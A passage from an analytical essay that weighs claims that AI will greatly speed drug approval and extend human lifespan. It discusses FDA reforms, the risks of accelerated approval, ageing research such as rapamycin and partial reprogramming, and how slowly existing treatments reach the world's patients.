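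OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) makes the same diagnosis but proposes different remedies. It compares a median of 8.3 years of clinical development with 9.9 months of FDA review and concludes that trials are the bottleneck. Their average length rose from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 to 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018. OpenAI asks governments to make medical data easier for AI to use, give universities and national laboratories access to advanced AI, train scientists to work with it, and pay for more laboratories, factories and trial capacity. It does not ask for looser approval standards.

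Both companies have an interest in the outcome. The Petrie-Flom Center essay on AI and the FDA points out that Anthropic has presented a model meant to make drug design ten times faster. Such a model is worth more if the drugs can reach the market quickly. OpenAI counts about 200,000 weekly users doing professional work in the life sciences, and public money for AI access and computing power would partly go to companies like it. These interests are a reason to look harder at the companies' remedies and at what they leave out, but not to doubt their timings, which agree with those of academic researchers.

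### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

| Area | Main change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Animal testing | FDA draft guidance in December 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 on using fewer animal studies | Unknown |
| Speed of review | Vouchers for a decision within one to two months | Several approvals came at least eight months sooner |
| Amount of evidence | Draft guidance in 2026 on when one main trial is enough | Unknown |
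| Evidence from AI | First AI tool accepted for use in drug trials, December 2025 | Unknown |

Companies have traditionally tested conventional drugs in two animal species before testing them in people, and developing a single antibody can take hundreds of animals. The new guidance lets them skip studies that would add little, for example when scientists already understand that class of drug well. It also lets them use human cells or computer models for some questions. HHS, which wrote the plan, expects clearer animal testing and manufacturing requirements for first trials to save a total of 6 to 12 months.

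HHS is also planning a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare applications and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives, instead of waiting for the whole file. The FDA is considering a rule under which a trial at many hospitals would need only one ethics review. These changes are sensible, but companies often design their trials badly, according to Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of an AI company that works on trials. He warned in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success".

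The FDA's national priority voucher programme is the only reform with measured results. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced it in June 2025. It was meant to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities, including affordability and domestic manufacturing. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 of which had been approved by November 2026. One of the 12 was enlicitide, the first pill of its kind for lowering LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease.

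So the FDA can review at least some drugs in far less time. It's much less clear that it could do so for all drugs, because staff chose these ones and gave them extra attention. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*). A letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026) objected that rushed reviews endanger patients and that politics affected the choice of drugs. The FDA's drug director declined to sign off on approvals because he doubted that the programme was legal, according to people who spoke to Newsday. *FDA Shows Caution, Delays Trump-Backed Fast-Track Drugs Over Risks* (Singh, 2026), citing documents seen by Reuters, reported that agency scientists also delayed several of the reviews over worries about safety, effectiveness and trial data. These delays suggest that the extra months of review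 are useful.

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but HHS says it is still running.

The change to evidence standards mainly clarifies how a company can win approval with one good trial plus supporting evidence, rather than the two trials traditionally expected. In November 2025 FDA leaders also proposed an approval route for treatments made for one patient at a time. An infant had earlier received a gene-editing therapy that doctors developed in six months for his particular mutation. Diseases like his are very rare, so this route will do little to reduce global mortality unless it later extends to common conditions.

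Regulators have accepted very little evidence generated by AI. The AI tool AIM-NASH, which the EMA accepted in March 2025 and the FDA approved that December, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. It makes an existing measurement more consistent but doesn't shorten the trial. The Petrie-Flom Center essay suggests that regulators could accept more AI-generated evidence if companies tested their models against real patient outcomes, let reviewers see the training data and known failures, and kept monitoring the drug after approval.

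### Approving too late and approving too early

A drug regulator can err by delaying a good drug while people die waiting for it, or by approving a harmful one. The second error is far more visible, because patients injured by a drug can be identified and can sue, while those who die before an approval usually never learn that the drug would have saved them. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this difference in visibility makes the agency too cautious.

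If a new drug eventually prevented a tenth of the world's 9.5 million annual deaths from ischaemic heart disease, each year of delay in making it available would mean up to 950,000 people dying earlier than they would have with the drug.

Approving a harmful drug can also do great damage. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, got an ordinary approval in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

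Accelerated approval provides the best record of what happens when regulators accept less evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. Of the 340 drugs that Wong and colleagues studied, 64 took this route. They needed a median of 4.9 years of human testing, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme. Part of the difference arises because many of these drugs treat cancers whose trials are short anyway.

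In a 2024 JAMA study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10 (22%), and 7 (15%) were still undecided. Only 20 (43%) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. The FDA therefore converted at least nine without such proof, often because the drugs did well on another surrogate.

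One of the biggest successes was imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia. It won accelerated approval in 2001, less than three years after its first human trial began, and many patients now live about as long as people without the disease. The FDA also gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which should make such cases rarer.

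Whether early approval is worth it depends on a few quantities. Suppose it brings a drug to patients *D* years sooner and the drug saves *B* lives a year if it works. There is a probability *q* that it is harmful instead, in which case it costs *H* lives a year for the *T* years until somebody finds out. Early approval then saves lives on average if

(1 − *q*) × *B* × *D* > *q* × *H* × *T*.

Wong and colleagues found a difference of 2.3 years, which can serve as *D*, and withdrawals took 3.6 years in the later part of Liu's study, which can serve as *T*. If a bad drug kills as many people a year as a good one saves, as could be the case for a deadly cancer, early approval is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 39%. Millions of healthy people may take a preventive pill before it has had time to save many of them, so *H* could be ten times *B*, which would lower the limit to 6%.

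Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model in 2019. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will look beneficial in a trial. In their model, the best chance to accept was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer. On this view, the FDA is too strict about some diseases and slightly too lenient about others.

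The right standard of evidence also depends on what share of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their final trials, half of them work, and each trial detects 90% of the working ones. If regulators require one successful trial, they approve 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones. If they require two, they approve 405 working drugs and almost no useless ones, so the second trial excludes about 12 useless drugs but also 45 working ones. If AI raised the share of drugs that work to 90%, the second trial would exclude two or three useless drugs and 81 working ones.

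Amodei is therefore right in principle that regulators should loosen their requirements if drugs get much better. But they would learn of the improvement mainly from trials of the first few years of AI-designed drugs, which would be run under the old rules.

### What a flood of new drugs would do

Amodei warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the regulators. This would happen if drug applications arrived faster than an agency could review them. If an agency can review 50 new drugs a year and receives 100, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After five years, the backlog is 250 drugs, and a company that applies has to wait five years for its turn.

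The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 but is showing some signs of strain. The share of deadlines it missed rose to 11% in the third quarter of that year, from an average of 4% (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*). For the whole year, though, an FDA official told a meeting that the drug centre had met its goals 96% of the time (RAPS). The main problem seems to be a shortage of staff. Many employees left in 2025, and the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It has had no permanent commissioner since May, and some analysts expect none for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

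The FDA could avoid being overloaded by a surge in applications. Companies paid it $1.458 billion in drug review fees in fiscal 2025, and it had the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff for that work. More applications would bring in more fees, and the fall in review times after 1992 followed hiring paid for with fees. The FDA began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025, and an AI that can design drugs could presumably check much of an application too. The agency would also have time to prepare, because at today's pace an AI-designed drug that enters human testing now will not need a final review for six or seven years.

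A surge in applications would first strain the FDA office that clears new trials. A trial may begin 30 days after the application unless the FDA objects, so too many applications would lead to hasty checks or more objections rather than a long queue.

A queue for drug approval would make delaying AI less harmful while the queue lasted, as would a shortage of trial places. Regulators could use the extra year to prepare.

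Companies can also run trials in other countries. China overtook the United States in share of Phase 1 trials in 2021, and by 2024 it had 39% of all newly registered trials. Chinese researchers can start testing some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, in people on their own initiative, with weaker oversight and quality control. Experts who spoke to Clinical Trials Arena doubt that the American plan goes far enough to bring companies back.

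So far, only early testing has moved to more permissive countries. More than half of new drugs launch first in the United States, where a company needs FDA approval to sell them. In 2022 the agency refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China, and asked for a trial that included patients like those in the United States. Testing in a permissive country can give researchers human data a year or so earlier, but most of the world's patients will wait just as long for large trials unless their own regulators accept the results.

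## Whether AI could slow or reverse ageing

Amodei's figure of 150 years for the human lifespan and Bostrom's figure of 1,400 both depend on medicine acting on ageing itself, since curing all cancers and all diseases of the heart and circulation would add only about eight years to the average life. In a second version of his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that ageing stays untreated, and superintelligence then adds 20 years to the average person's remaining life instead of 1,360.

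### What a treatment can do to the risk of death

Many treatments, such as blood pressure pills, lower the mortality hazard once but leave it rising with age as fast as before. A drug that slowed ageing would make the hazard rise more slowly, doubling every 16 years, say, instead of the usual eight. Rejuvenation would give an old person the hazard of someone younger.

The table compares these effects for a 60-year-old with a 1% risk of dying within a year, which is roughly normal in a rich country.

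| Treatment at 60 | Yearly risk just afterwards | Yearly risk at 76 | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 22 |
| Halves the hazard once | 0.5% | 2% | 28 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 1% | 2% | 32 |
| Stops ageing at 60 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Returns the body to 30, after which it ages normally | 0.07% | 0.3% | 49 |
| Returns the body to 30 and keeps it there | 0.07% | 0.07% | 1,400 |

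Slowing ageing does not lower a 60-year-old's risk of death at first, but by age 76 it works as well as a treatment that halves that risk, and after that it works better. A single rejuvenation adds 27 years of life. Only a treatment that both rejuvenates the body and prevents it from ageing again produces a lifespan of many centuries.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

If the hazard stays at a constant level *m*, the share of people still alive after *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and the average time they have left is

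∫ e^(−*mt*) d*t* = 1/*m*.

If people's annual risk of death stayed within Bostrom's range for healthy young adults, they would live an average of 1,250 to 2,000 years. At a constant risk of 0.07% a year, the average would be about 1,400 years, with about 7% of people dying in the first century and half within 990 years.

Bostrom considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But it is extremely demanding biologically. Most people who die in their early twenties die of external causes, so a permanent hazard of 0.07% requires that hearts, brains and immune systems almost never fail, at any age.

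Even near-complete success against ageing would fall far short of Bostrom's figure. If everyone began with a young adult's risk of death and then aged at a tenth of the present speed, so that the risk doubled every 80 years, the average person would live about 250 more years. That would still be an extraordinary change, but it is less than a fifth of what Bostrom gives.

### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

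The best evidence that a drug can slow ageing in a mammal comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Three laboratories separately test each drug in genetically mixed mice of both sexes. They use enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and they publish failures as well as successes. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) counts 14 drugs or combinations that have significantly lengthened life in at least one sex, including nine that worked only in males.

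The most successful single drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to stop transplant patients from rejecting organs. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that promotes growth when nutrients are plentiful. According to *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026), at least twelve groups outside the programme have also tested its effect on lifespan. Most found that treated mice lived longer, though the size of the effect varied widely with the dose and the strain of mouse.

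| Intervention | Animals | Increase in median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | Genetically mixed mice | 23% in males, 26% in females |
| Rapamycin and acarbose, a diabetes drug | Genetically mixed mice | 29% in males |
| Rapamycin and trametinib, a cancer drug | Hybrid mice | 27% in males, 35% in females |
| 30% less food | Outbred female mice, two studies | 18% and 26% |
| Ames dwarf mutation, which reduces growth hormone | Mice | Over 40% |
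| Rapamycin | 66 marmosets, including controls | 15% (preliminary) |

The dwarf mutation has the largest effect, but adults probably couldn't get the same benefit from a drug. When researchers gave young dwarf mice growth hormone for six weeks, the extra lifespan disappeared. Rapamycin is more encouraging in this respect because it works well even in mice that start taking it in middle age.

Rapamycin seems to affect ageing broadly rather than only acting against cancer. About 80% of the programme's mice die of cancer, so a drug that only fought cancer could still extend their lives. To test whether rapamycin does more, researchers examined treated mice at 22 months, when most would still have been alive. Nine out of ten kinds of age-related damage were less common than in untreated mice, and five of those differences, including the ones in the heart and liver, were statistically significant.

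It's hard to know what such a drug would do for people. If it lengthened human life by the same proportion as in mice, a 25% increase would add about 20 years. But *Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci* describes two large studies in which rapamycin, started at 16 months, lowered the death rate by about a quarter without raising median lifespan. Lowering the human death rate by a quarter would add only 3.3 years.

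Results in longer-lived animals are sparse. Rhesus monkeys on restricted diets lived longer in one long study but not in another. A trial of rapamycin in pet dogs had enrolled 158 by 2025 but has not reported whether they live longer. No drug is known to slow ageing in people. Rapamycin can suppress the human immune system and raise blood sugar and blood fats, and these effects may matter more for a 70-year-old person than for a mouse in a clean laboratory.

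Many of the largest reported gains in mouse lifespan from drugs may not hold up. *Sex-specific insights into drug-induced lifespan extension and weight loss in mice* examined a database of 373 experiments with 134 compounds and found that most of the largest effects have not been independently confirmed, including some from the 1950s and 1960s.

### Resetting old cells

Even the best of these drugs delay old age by only a fraction of a lifetime. Hopes of reversing it rest largely on the work of Shinya Yamanaka, who showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. The process resets the cell's epigenetic marks, chemical changes that control which genes are active and that shift with age. It also erases the cell's identity, which would be disastrous in the heart and can cause tumours.

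Partial reprogramming switches the genes on briefly, in the hope of making the cell younger while it keeps its identity. Researchers often leave out the gene c-Myc because it may increase the risk of tumours, as *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors* explains. They call the remaining three genes OSK.

In one early experiment, mice with a disease resembling premature ageing had all four genes switched on for two days a week. Their median lifespan rose by 33%, according to *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*. In a later experiment, a single treatment lasting two and a half weeks lengthened life by 15%, and *Age reprogramming* reports that some benefits were still present six months later. These mice have a genetic fault that normal old animals lack, so a treatment might help them without affecting ordinary ageing.

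*Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, published in 2024, describes a more relevant test. Researchers used viruses to deliver OSK to normal mice aged 124 weeks, roughly equivalent to 77-year-old people, and switched the genes on every other week. The treated mice were less frail, and their remaining lives were 109% longer than those of untreated mice.

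The untreated mice lived about nine more weeks and the treated ones about eighteen and a half, so the doubling made their whole lives only about 7% longer. Longer survival doesn't establish that the mice became younger, because a treatment that sharply lowered their risk of death without reversing ageing could have had the same effect. The improvement in frailty is some evidence of reversal. Still, hardly any other treatment has done so much for animals so close to death, and this was a first attempt with a crude delivery method.

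### The first trial in people

Life Biosciences, a Boston company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, is testing partial reprogramming in people. Sinclair thinks ageing results largely from "the loss of epigenetic information, not irreversible damage", as he put it in a company announcement. If he is right, old cells may still contain most of what they need to work like young ones.

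The company's treatment, ER-100, carries the OSK genes into the eye in a harmless virus. Patients then take the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. Researchers had earlier used OSK to reverse vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In monkeys with an injured optic nerve, ER-100 reduced the loss of nerve fibres and of the retina's electrical response, according to Ophthalmology Times.

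The FDA allowed the trial to begin in January 2026, and the first participant had received the treatment by June (Ledford 2026, *World-first*). Results for three people with glaucoma followed in October at a meeting of eye doctors (Park 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). None of the three had a serious side effect in the first 56 days. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, according to Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration*.

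The safety result is useful, and the trial has moved to a dose three times as high. The improvement in vision is much weaker evidence, because the trial has no placebo group and scores on visual field tests vary between visits and often improve with practice. The company plans to treat 18 people in all and follow them for up to five years, which should show more clearly whether the treated eyes develop tumours or other late problems.

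Complete success would restore some sight to people with glaucoma, but it would not directly affect mortality. The eye is also one of the easiest places to start, because it is small and largely sealed off from the rest of the body. To lower the risk of death, doctors would have to deliver the genes to the heart, blood vessels, brain and immune system, in the right dose for each kind of cell. Life Biosciences has encouraging results in mice with liver disease but has not yet tested that treatment in people.

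### What AI has contributed

None of the treatments described so far depended on AI, which has helped mainly with designing proteins and finding patterns in data. In August 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised language model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. Cells that received the new versions produced stem-cell markers at more than 50 times the usual level. This could make reprogramming more efficient, but the experiment used cells in a dish, and more powerful reprogramming is not necessarily safer in an animal.

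Austad and colleagues describe another promising result, from a study of mice that were on one of four drugs or a restricted diet. Researchers measured 1,051 chemical features in the mice's blood and trained a machine-learning model to predict how much longer each group would live. They left each treatment out of the training in turn and tested the model on it. In males, the model correctly predicted that all five treatments would lengthen life.

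The model also predicted longer lives for female mice on two drugs that don't lengthen female lives. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the sexes share some chemical changes. A company relying on the model would also have picked two drugs that don't work in females.

Such models have few successes to learn from, only 14 drugs or combinations in the testing programme and none in people. Fewer than 20% of the drugs that human experts suggest to the programme lengthen life, which is a low standard to beat, but Austad and colleagues see no evidence yet that language models do better. Another group has used AI agents to search millions of molecular profiles for candidates, but nobody knows whether those drugs will work in mice.

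Faster experiments could provide more data. Worms age about 50 times as fast as mice, and one project proposes to use robots and AI to test a million treatments on them for under $5 million. But worms lack many of the hormones and organs through which drugs affect mammals. A full lifespan test in mice takes three to four years. Austad and colleagues have found 12 changes in tissues and blood that many kinds of slow-ageing mice share. If these changes reliably distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, researchers could run tests about four times as fast and at a twentieth of the cost. More capable AI would probably need the extra attempts that faster tests would allow.

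### Why proof in people is slow

A study can follow mice for their whole lives in three years, while a similar study of people would take most of a century. Austad and colleagues think that proving a longevity drug works in ageing people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best-known plan for a shorter trial is Targeting Aging with Metformin, or TAME. It would test whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays the first of several common diseases of old age, an outcome that FDA officials have accepted in discussions. After nearly a decade, nobody has provided the roughly $50 million it needs. Metformin is off patent, so no company would make much money from it. Metformin may also be the wrong drug to test, since the testing programme could not confirm that it extends the lives of mice when given alone.

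Researchers would like to use biological age as a surrogate endpoint. They estimate it from markers that change with age, such as epigenetic marks on DNA. Austad and colleagues compare these markers to a car's odometer. To find out whether a drug has slowed ageing, researchers have to take two readings, far enough apart for untreated people to have aged measurably. An indicator of the speed of ageing, like a speedometer, might require only one reading, but the candidate indicators come mostly from one research group's work on one stock of mice.

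No such marker can yet stand in for survival. As with Alzheimer's disease, researchers have no successful treatment to validate one against.

Reprogramming may also be hard to assess with epigenetic tests. *Current advances and future prospects of cell reprogramming in progeroid syndromes* notes that the genes used in reprogramming act directly on the epigenetic marks. A younger age on such a test may therefore show only that the genes were switched on.

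### What a trial in old people could show

Researchers could avoid relying on markers by testing treatments on people old enough that many would otherwise die during the trial. With the risk used in the earlier table, 5.7% of 80-year-olds die within a year and about 18% within three. The formula for trial size from the section on clinical trials then gives these numbers, if each treatment works at once:

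| Effect of the treatment at 80 | Deaths within three years | Participants needed, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | |
| Lowers the hazard by a quarter | 13.6% | 3,300 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 16.7% | 54,000 |
| Gives the person the hazard of a 60-year-old | 3.4% | 180 |

A treatment that made 80-year-olds as healthy as 60-year-olds would be very easy to prove effective. A few hospitals could do it within about four years, including recruitment, without a marker of biological age. A drug that worked as well in people as rapamycin did in the outbred mice would need an ordinary large trial. The effect of a drug that only slows ageing would be the hardest to detect, because its benefits take so long to build up.

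If the treatment is very powerful, the time needed to prove that it works is therefore a weaker objection to AI-driven rejuvenation than it first appears. But a trial like this would provide little evidence about whether healthy 40-year-olds should take it, because a cancer that appears after 15 years matters much more to them.

It also could not confirm the 1,400 years. If doctors returned 10,000 people to the state of 30-year-olds, seven or eight would die in the first year whether or not the treatment had also stopped them from ageing again. In the tenth year, about seven would die if it had stopped ageing and about 17 if it had not. Finding out whether the treatment had stopped ageing would take about as long as people normally take to grow old.

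### Olshansky's case against radical life extension

Jay Olshansky, who studies the limits of human longevity, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow early in the twenty-first century. In 2024 he and his colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that this had happened, based on death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations.

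Life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly, and people were dying at more similar ages. Peter Attia, a physician who writes about longevity, summarises the finding as people crowding towards a limit that has not moved. Olshansky and his colleagues estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100 unless medicine can considerably slow ageing (summary in German by sportärztezeitung).

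In the United States, age-adjusted death rates fell by 37% for heart disease and 27% for cancer between 2000 and 2019, but life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years. The Gompertz formula gives almost the same gain, 2.1 years, because the two causes accounted for about half of deaths, so cutting them by around a third lowers the overall death rate by about a sixth. Japanese women now live to about 87 on average. Raising that average to 110 would require death rates at every adult age to fall by about 86%.

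Researchers who hope to treat ageing mostly accept these trends but dispute what follows from them. Blagosklonny (2021) had already argued in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that medicine has treated individual diseases and left ageing alone. Animals show no fixed limit on lifespan, because diets, drugs and mutations that slow their ageing also raise their maximum lifespan. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that the study is about past advances, and he wants more ambitious research. Austad has a long-standing bet with Olshansky that somebody alive in 2000 will live to 150.

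Olshansky's *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing, which are what AI is supposed to produce, so the disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Trends from a period without any such treatment can't show how well one would work. They are evidence against expecting very long lives from better treatments for one disease after another, even with AI's help.

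The trends also affect how many people would die because of a delay in AI. If ordinary medicine is running into diminishing returns, it will prevent fewer deaths during the delay, so a delay of the same length would lead to more avoidable deaths, provided that AI can do better.

### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the pace of progress at which people's remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for every year that passes. Reaching it wouldn't require inventing a permanent cure for ageing all at once, because a treatment that gives a 60-year-old 27 more years also gives researchers 27 years to find the next one. The biologist Aubrey de Grey argued for this idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). At the time, Sinclair was suggesting that medicine could add perhaps 30% to the human lifespan, and de Grey thought that even a modest success would soon lead to much larger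 ones.

For a person's risk of death to stop rising as they age, the death rate at each age has to fall by about 8.3% a year, which halves it every eight years. A person who turned 68 would then still be at risk of dying, but the risk would be the same as at 60.

The worldwide fall of 30% in the age-standardised death rate between 2000 and 2023 is about 1.5% a year. Escape velocity would require progress five to six times as fast, so the tenfold acceleration that Amodei forecasts would be more than enough in theory. But much of the recent fall came from preventing child deaths and bringing existing medicine to poorer countries, which can't continue for long at ten times the pace. After a decade at that pace, death rates would be down by almost 80%, slightly more than the share of deaths that noncommunicable diseases cause today. Any further progress would have to come almost entirely from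 reversing ageing.

The first sign that ageing could be reversed would probably come from mice. If researchers could repeatedly rejuvenate old mice, some would live to twice the usual age, far longer than mice given rapamycin have lived. The experiment would take only about six years.

People would be harder to keep alive this way, because each new treatment would have to deal with the problems that earlier ones left. Some of these may take more than a century to become serious. Nobody has lived past 122, so doctors have never seen what goes wrong in a human brain at 150. A mouse that lives for six years may never develop the same faults.

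## Getting treatments to everyone who needs them

An approved treatment lowers mortality only if companies make enough of it, somebody pays for it, health workers deliver it, and patients take it. If each of these four steps succeeds for 80% of the people who reach it, only 41% of the people who need the treatment will take it (0.8⁴). A drug that halves the risk of dying from a disease would then lower deaths from it by about 20%.

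Even more people miss out on effective treatment for high blood pressure. The pills work well, their patents ran out long ago, and a year's supply can cost a few dollars. Yet WHO estimated in 2023 that 54% of adults with high blood pressure had a diagnosis, 42% were taking treatment, and only 21% had the condition under control. Doctors could help most of the others with existing treatments.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

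| Condition | Deaths a year | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 2.8 million (preventable deaths only) | Cheap daily pills |
| Hepatitis B and C | 1.3 million | A vaccine and long-term drugs for B, a cure for C |
| Tuberculosis (TB) | 1.13 million | Antibiotics that cure most patients |
| HIV | 630,000 | Daily pills that allow a nearly normal lifespan |
| Malaria | 610,000 | Bed nets, drugs and two vaccines |
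| Measles | 95,000 | A vaccine |

The tuberculosis figure is for 2025 and comes from WHO's latest report, as summarised in CIDRAP's *WHO: Funding cuts threaten global progress against TB*. The malaria figure is calculated from allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026), which gives 579,000 deaths in Africa in 2024 and puts the continent's share of the world total at 95%. For blood pressure, WHO calculated that treating patients as well as the best-performing countries do would prevent 76 million deaths by 2050, an average of 2.8 million a year. The other figures are WHO and UNAIDS estimates for various years between 2022 and 2024.

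These deaths total about 6.6 million a year. Existing medicine wouldn't prevent all of them, since some patients have drug-resistant infections or see a doctor too late. But the table leaves out many deaths that good care could prevent, including those of newborns and women in childbirth.

In 2018, Margaret Kruk and colleagues made a broader estimate by comparing survival in 137 low- and middle-income countries with survival in rich countries that have strong health systems. They concluded that health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths a year. About 3.6 million of these deaths were among people who never got care, and 5 million were among people whose care was too poor to save them. A reasonable range is therefore 6 to 9 million deaths a year, or between a tenth and a seventh of the world total.

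Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day includes everyone who dies for lack of an existing treatment. AI could save these people without discovering anything new, by improving health care or making their countries richer.

Discovery can also improve delivery, because a better drug can be easier to deliver. Treatment for drug-resistant TB used to take up to 24 months and included painful injections. A newer course of pills takes six months, and CIDRAP reports that the share of patients receiving it rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. WHO aims to reduce TB deaths by 95% between 2015 and 2035, and they have fallen by 35% so far. According to WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025), countries can meet the target only with major breakthroughs, such as a new vaccine in widespread use.

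### How long past treatments took to spread

| Treatment | First approved or in use | How far it had spread | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1981 | Half of the world's infants, around 2005 | About 24 years |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | Half of all people with HIV, 2016 | 20 years |
| Hepatitis C cure | 2013 | A fifth of infected people, 2022 | 9 years, and still far from half |
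| RTS,S malaria vaccine | 2015 | Start of routine use beyond the pilot countries, 2024 | 9 years |

In 1996 doctors began combining three HIV drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half within a year. Worldwide, annual HIV deaths kept rising until 2004, when they reached about 2.1 million. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 until 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350. Two large donors then began paying for treatment in poor countries: the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme. The pills now cost less than $40 a year, and more than 31 million people take HIV treatment.

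The hepatitis B vaccine cost about $100 for three doses when it went on sale. WHO did not recommend it for all infants until 1992, and in 2000 only about 30% were getting it. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, then helped pay for it, and competition between manufacturers brought the price below a dollar a dose. Coverage is now 84%. Deaths will take much longer to fall, because the liver disease caused by infection in infancy usually kills in middle age, and children vaccinated in 2005 are only 21 today.

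The pills that cure hepatitis C show how much access to treatment depends on national governments. Sofosbuvir, the first of the modern drugs, cost $84,000 per course in the United States. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price of $900, and local companies later made generic versions for under $100. The government tested around 50 million people in seven months and has treated more than 4 million. The infection rate fell from about 10% to under 1%. Many other countries could have bought equally cheap generics, but by 2022 only a fifth of infected people worldwide had received treatment.

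RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, took longer partly because of doubts about its safety. European regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but the main trial had recorded more cases of meningitis among vaccinated children. WHO asked for large pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, which began in 2019 and did not confirm the danger. WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021. The manufacturer could supply only 18 million doses for 2023 to 2025, far fewer than African countries wanted. A second vaccine later eased the shortage.

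allAfrica reports that 25 African countries now offer the malaria vaccine, and that a 2026 *Lancet* study found it had lowered children's risk of death in the pilot countries by an eighth. Part of the remaining difficulty is ensuring that each child completes the four-dose course, which ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026) describes as a test for the programme.

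Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, has had a much faster start. In one trial, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. Its maker, Gilead, licensed six generic manufacturers to supply 120 countries before American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Generic versions are due in 2027 at $40 a year, compared with an American list price of over $28,000. But donors initially planned to reach only 2 million people over three years, and about 1.3 million people contract HIV each year.

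Price, the number of manufacturers and advance funding explain much of the difference between these cases. People can change all three, so AI-designed drugs wouldn't necessarily take 20 years to reach poor countries. Lenacapavir arrived after a short delay because of planning that did not require AI. But it also benefited from clinics and supply networks that donors had spent two decades building for older HIV drugs, and a treatment for a neglected disease would not have these.

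Even long-established methods can fail to reach people. Namibia sprays houses with insecticide to kill malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that one campaign reached about 40% of targeted households, compared with the 85% that WHO recommends. The health ministry blames low participation. Progress can also be quick. AllAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that the country's recorded malaria deaths fell by 44%, from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025. Weather and changes in reporting can affect a single year's figures, but a fall that large suggests countries could save many more people with the tools they have.

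### What the aid cuts did

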